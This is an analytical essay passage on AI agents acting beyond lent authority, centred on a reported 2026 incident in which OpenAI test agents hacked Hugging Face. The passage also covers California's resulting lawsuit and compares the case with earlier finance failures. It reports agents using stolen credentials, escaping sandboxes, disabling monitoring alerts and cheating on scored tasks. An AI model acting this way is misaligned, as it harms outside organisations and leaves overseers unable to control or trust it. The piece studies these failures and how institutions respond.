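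The scoring may have encouraged this. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, examined it with two colleagues. An agent that couldn't solve a problem got the same failing mark whether it said so or the testers caught it cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), a Romanian article based on *Fortune*'s reporting. Such an agent therefore had nothing to lose by trying to cheat.

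OpenAI's models affected Hugging Face, and California alleges that they also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports. Another developer, Anthropic, disclosed in July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during evaluations that weren't set up properly.

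### Access that nobody lent

OpenAI had given its agents computers, a task and a closed space to work in. Hugging Face had given them no authority, but they got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

This is a problem for both sides of the dispute. The sceptic expects institutions to refuse, but an agent that breaks in doesn't need anyone's consent. Those who reply that a principal lends an agent its standing must account for agents that went well beyond what they were lent. Much of the remaining constraint depends on the principal's limits, which hold only as well as the software that enforces them.

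Still, the agents did not gain standing. A stolen login works only until its owner notices and cancels it, and it could not have given the agents a contract that Hugging Face had to honour or a bank account that would still be open a month later. Agents that steal access can copy data or cause damage, but to run a business for a year they would still need landlords, suppliers and banks that knew whom to bill.

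The Hugging Face attack is also a single event, so it can't show how often agents behave this way. Simulations are better for that because testers know how many runs they started. In September 2026, *The Next Web* reported on simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. With OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate would presumably be lower with the safeguards on, but the comparison gives no reason to expect that more capable models will stay within their assigned tasks unless they are made to.

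### Whose act the attack was

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agent was responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found, and attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model.

In its 26 August post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI warned that without proper safeguards, capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). That is probably a fair description of what happened, but someone can still be responsible for actions nobody directed, as when Knight's router bought shares that no one at Knight wanted.

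Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He blamed a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and rejected what he called "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. It said it had investigated openly and would keep working with Bonta's office.

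The federal anti-hacking statute in Amazon's case against Perplexity covers intentional access, and it would be hard to show that anyone at OpenAI intended this attack. California's two main claims instead concern OpenAI's own conduct. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, is that the company misled people about how safely it develops its models and that it let agents into other organisations' systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers a community or a considerable number of people. The tribunal in the Air Canada case similarly asked whether the airline had been careful, not what the chatbot had intended.

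The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, though it might count many more. California also wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. No court has ruled on any of this.

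This attack was easier to trace to a company than others may be. The agents ran on OpenAI's systems during its own test, and the company had records and chose to publish an account. If 700 agents belonging to dozens of small firms had attacked Hugging Face through rented computers, investigators would have had much more trouble finding someone to sue, and some of those firms could not have paid damages.

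### Pauses, resumptions and a shelved release

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent escaped from its sandbox again, this time during a training run, and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

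Automatic detection is one improvement that could make up for people checking less. It apparently worked in this case, and in a sense Knight's 97 emails worked too, but neither warning was connected to a person or system that would halt the software. If a bank emails an owner at three in the morning about an unusual order, she has the same problem unless the bank also holds the payment.

After the September escape, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security problems. Both decisions set OpenAI back in a competitive industry, which is evidence that a company can tighten its safeguards despite competition.

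In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press. A month later, OpenAI found in a research report that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

Public authorities took longer to act than OpenAI did. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. California served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued the company the following month. OpenAI can resume training whenever it likes, but a court could impose conditions that the company cannot lift.

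Some evidence suggests that competition contributed to these failures. Financiarul, following *Fortune*, describes an industry in which security checks compete with release dates. Developers run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely largely on other models to monitor them, so people may see scores rise without noticing how the agents achieved them. Bonta makes a similar accusation about speed, though he is OpenAI's opponent in court. Even without competition, people would find it hard to supervise training on this scale.

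### Steady erosion, or a cycle

In these cases, institutions restored at least some checks after a failure, though some took much longer than others. If competition steadily erodes the institutional constraint, checks should instead weaken and stay weak.

| | Early sign of trouble | First withdrawal or halt | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naked market access | Mistaken orders for Google shares, September 2008 | Ban took effect in July 2011 | The ban remained, and regulators fined firms with weak controls |
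| Unread affidavits | Wells Fargo's shortened deadlines, March 2008 | Three companies halted foreclosures or evictions in autumn 2010 | Foreclosures resumed, with new standards and a monitor from 2012 |
| OpenAI's agents | Alleged access to Australian government data, June 2026 | Two-week training pause, announced in August 2026 | Training resumed, an agent escaped again, and OpenAI paused a second time |

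The pattern looks more like loosening, failure and tightening than steady erosion. Institutions tightened the checks, but delegation mostly continued. Hedge funds kept trading under brokers' identifiers, and OpenAI went back to training agents after its first pause. One part of the erosion claim can therefore hold without the other, since firms can delegate as much as before, or more, while a regulator restores the checks.

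The SEC restored checks on trading by requiring automated limits that the broker controlled and the chief executive vouched for. It didn't require a person to read each order, which would have been impractical at 1,000 orders a second. The mortgage settlement, by contrast, required people to read what they signed, because a court needs a witness who knows the facts. Automated approval in coding tools, which spread in autumn 2026, resembles the SEC's approach, except that no regulator sets the standard.

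It is less clear whether institutions can tighten their rules fast enough. More than two years passed between the shortened deadlines and the first halts, and in that time bank employees signed unread affidavits only as fast as they could by hand. Knight lost $460 million in less than an hour. If software does the damage, a rule that arrives three years later can only prevent future harm.

Case reports are also a biased sample. People write them when something goes wrong and rarely investigate an agent that works as intended, so the reports make lent authority look more dangerous than it usually is. Naked access, for example, may have carried more than a third of American share trading at its peak, and most of those orders presumably did what the customer wanted.

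The same selection makes a cycle seem more likely. A case that ends with a fine or a settlement has, by definition, reached the stage at which an institution tightened its rules. If checks weaken slowly and nothing dramatic happens, there is no audit, lawsuit or news story, and so no case to put in the table. The affidavits nearly went unnoticed in this way. Wells Fargo's senior managers knew that staff weren't reading them, and the practice continued until lawyers for homeowners started asking signers at other companies about their daily work.

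The public may not learn of every failure. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, by the time the state sued, the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators there were more than 80.
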